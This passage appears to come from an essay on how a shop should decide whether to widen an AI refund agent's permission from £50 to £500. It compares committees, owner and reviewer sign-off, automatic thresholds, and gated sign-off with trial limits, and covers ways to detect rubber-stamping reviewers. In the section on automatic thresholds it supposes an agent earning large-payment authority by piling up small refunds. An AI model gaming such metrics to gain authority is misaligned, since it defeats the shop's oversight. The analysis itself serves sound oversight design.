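More importantly, a record of £20 refunds won't show how well the agent handles larger ones, whether it contains 300 cases or 3,000. A £400 refund may involve a damaged sofa, a dispute about who broke it and a customer who has prepared their story.

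The shop can get better evidence without giving the agent any new power. For each refund between £50 and £500, the agent records what it would do, and a member of staff decides without seeing its recommendation. Someone then reviews the disagreements, because staff make mistakes too. At 40 refunds a day, the shop would have 300 comparisons in eight working days and 3,000 in 15 weeks. This adds little work, since staff already have to handle these refunds. The comparisons won't show how fraudsters would respond to the new limit, because fraudsters still have to convince a person.

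### Routine deployment or business decision

A permission widening can look like an ordinary change or like the business-risk decisions that DORA leaves to senior people.

The case for treating the change as routine is that the new refund limit is a single value in a configuration file. A teammate can review it, a canary release can apply it to a few customers, and software can change it back. Many widenings are also trivial. If managers had to approve every one, most decisions would go to people who know little about them, which DORA advises against.

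The counterargument is that a person has to decide how much money the shop should risk to save staff time, because no test can determine that. Five minutes of work at £20 an hour costs £1.67, so one wrong £500 payment cancels the savings from 300 refunds. In the worst case, the new limit saves money only if the agent makes fewer than one more such mistake per 300 refunds than staff would. The shop would need about 900 clean tasks with larger refunds to bring the 95% bound down to that rate.

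A senior person at the shop can set a limit on how much the agent may lose the company in a month, and the team can adjust the agent's permissions within that limit. Raising the refund limit from £50 to £60 might then be routine. Raising it to £500 would probably allow losses above the monthly limit, so that decision would go to somebody with authority over the money. At a very large retailer, £500 might also be routine, because the possible loss would be small relative to the business.

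### Four ways to decide on £500

The shop could leave the decision to a committee, to the owner and a second reviewer, to an automatic rule, or to a person who signs only after an automatic gate:

| Design | What people add to the measurements | Who is accountable | How to record whether sign-off matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Knowledge from several departments and authority to accept a loss | The chair, by name | Each member writes down a limit before the discussion |
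| Owner and second reviewer | Knowledge of real refunds, and a check by somebody with different expertise | The owner for the results, the reviewer for the check | The reviewer chooses a limit before seeing the owner's |
| Automatic threshold | Nothing at the moment of widening, because people set the rule earlier | Whoever approved the rule | A person notes objections but can't block the decision |
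| Automatic gate, then sign-off with a trial limit and expiry date | A judgement about what the evidence leaves out | The person who signs, and the gate's owner for its tests | Some proposals that pass the gate skip sign-off at random |

A committee makes the most sense when the possible loss is large or affects several departments, because finance, fraud and legal staff might each notice a different problem. But if nine people vote for the new limit, each can blame the others, so one of them should sign by name. Comparing the notes made before the meeting with the final decision would show whether the discussion lowered the limit or added a condition. If it almost never does, the shop could collect written comments instead of meeting.

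The owner and a second reviewer could decide within a day or two. The owner knows the most about refunds but also gets credit for the savings, so a second opinion is useful. A reviewer from the fraud team would add more than another customer service manager, who may share the owner's assumptions. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse or choose a lower limit. The engineers using Kiro at Amazon had no such reviewer.

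#### Automatic thresholds

*Soei* (2026) proposes an automatic threshold for coding agents. An agent gets more autonomy for one class of tasks when its test results are good enough, and loses it when they worsen. Such a rule avoids a queue for approval and doesn't depend on reviewers who get tired. But if the shop's rule were simply "3,000 clean tasks", an agent could gain permission to make £500 payments by handling a long run of small refunds.

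A more complicated rule still depends on human judgement. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's score is 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. The rule gives the agent more authority only after the score has been high enough three times in a row. If trust and stability are both 0.9 and risk is 0.2, the score is 0.68. Somebody has to decide that larger refunds raise the risk to 0.9, and enter that value, before the score drops to 0.54, which is low enough to trigger a restriction.

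The study also doesn't test which actions should go in each level. Somebody has to choose the level for £500 refunds, perhaps long before anyone proposes one. That person is accountable for the result but may have changed jobs by the time the rule takes effect.

Automatic rules are better suited to reducing permissions than to widening them. If software wrongly restores the £50 limit, staff process some extra refunds, but if it wrongly raises the limit, the shop can lose money it never gets back. *Soei*, the Agentic Trust Framework and *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization* all let software cut an agent's authority without waiting for a person.

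#### An automatic gate followed by sign-off

With a gate, software checks the basic evidence before a request reaches a person. For the shop, that evidence could be 900 clean comparisons on refunds from £50 to £500, an alarm for unusual payments, and a tested way to restore the old limit. The person who signs doesn't need to recheck the figures and can consider whether the comparisons included enough disputes, how fraudsters might respond, when a wrong payment would be discovered, and whether the shop can afford the possible loss.

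Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, combine measurements with human sign-off and promote an agent separately for each skill. People must be correcting the agent's work rarely, and less often than three measurement periods earlier. The agent must also pass a quality test if one is available, and a person must authorise the promotion. In Sato's draft proposal for an internet standard, software likewise recommends changes in authority based on an agent's record, and people decide.

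Weber and Taneja's formula requires the correction rate to have fallen, so an agent that never needed correction could never qualify. They presumably didn't intend this, but it shows why somebody needs the power to question the gate. They also acknowledge that few corrections can mean the reviewer is careless, not that the agent is competent.

If the signer agrees, the shop could start with a trial in which the agent may pay up to £500 per refund but no more than £10,000 in total. The per-refund limit returns to £50 after eight weeks unless somebody renews the higher one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* recommends a fixed ceiling like the £10,000 total, which limits the loss from wrong refunds however badly the agent performs.

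The trial would be too small to prove a low error rate. If the average refund is £200, the money covers 50 refunds, and 50 refunds without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%. The trial is meant to show what the earlier comparisons couldn't, such as whether fraudsters react to the new limit. At two refunds a day, it would last five weeks, and finance would have the remaining three weeks to check the accounts before anyone decides on a renewal.

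An expiry date helps only if the signer sees new information at renewal. Otherwise people will probably renew the permission by habit. The signer should see the results of finance's check, any change to the model since the last decision, and every larger refund that the agent got wrong. If nobody renews the permission, staff can process the refunds themselves, so a lapse does little damage here. For an agent that keeps a payment service running, an unexpected lapse could cause an outage.

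A committee or an owner could use the same trial spending limit and expiry date. If the shop adopts the sign-off, the limit and the expiry date together and losses stay low, the limit might be the reason, and the sign-off might have had no effect.

### Measuring what the signature adds

For each request, the shop should record the proposed limit, the approved limit, any conditions added and the signer's reasons. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides and very short response times can indicate rubber-stamping. Those measures are easy to collect but have the same weakness as an approval board's rejection rate.

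Refused requests are easier to evaluate here than at an approval board. After refusing the £500 limit, the shop can let the agent keep recording what it would have paid while staff make the real decisions. If several of those payments would have been expensive mistakes, the refusal probably prevented a loss. If the agent makes no such mistakes in 3,000 refunds, the refusal may have cost the shop money.

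A company could measure the effect of sign-off directly by skipping the signature for a randomly chosen half of the requests that pass the gate, while keeping the same trial limits. It would have to exclude permissions that could cause a disaster. Suppose 10% of widenings lead to a significant loss without sign-off, and sign-off halves that share. The company would need about 435 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Requests are infrequent, which limits the harm from delaying them for sign-off but also slows the experiment. At 20 requests a month, it would take more than three and a half years.

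Test requests with a deliberate flaw would give an answer sooner. Weber and Taneja recommend such checks periodically to see whether reviewers are still paying attention. The shop might submit a record in which all 900 comparisons concern the same recalled kettle, after making sure that approval can't change the real limit. If a signer catches 15 of 20 such flaws, the long-run rate is probably between about 50% and 90%. That range is wide but enough to distinguish a careful signer from one who approves nearly everything.
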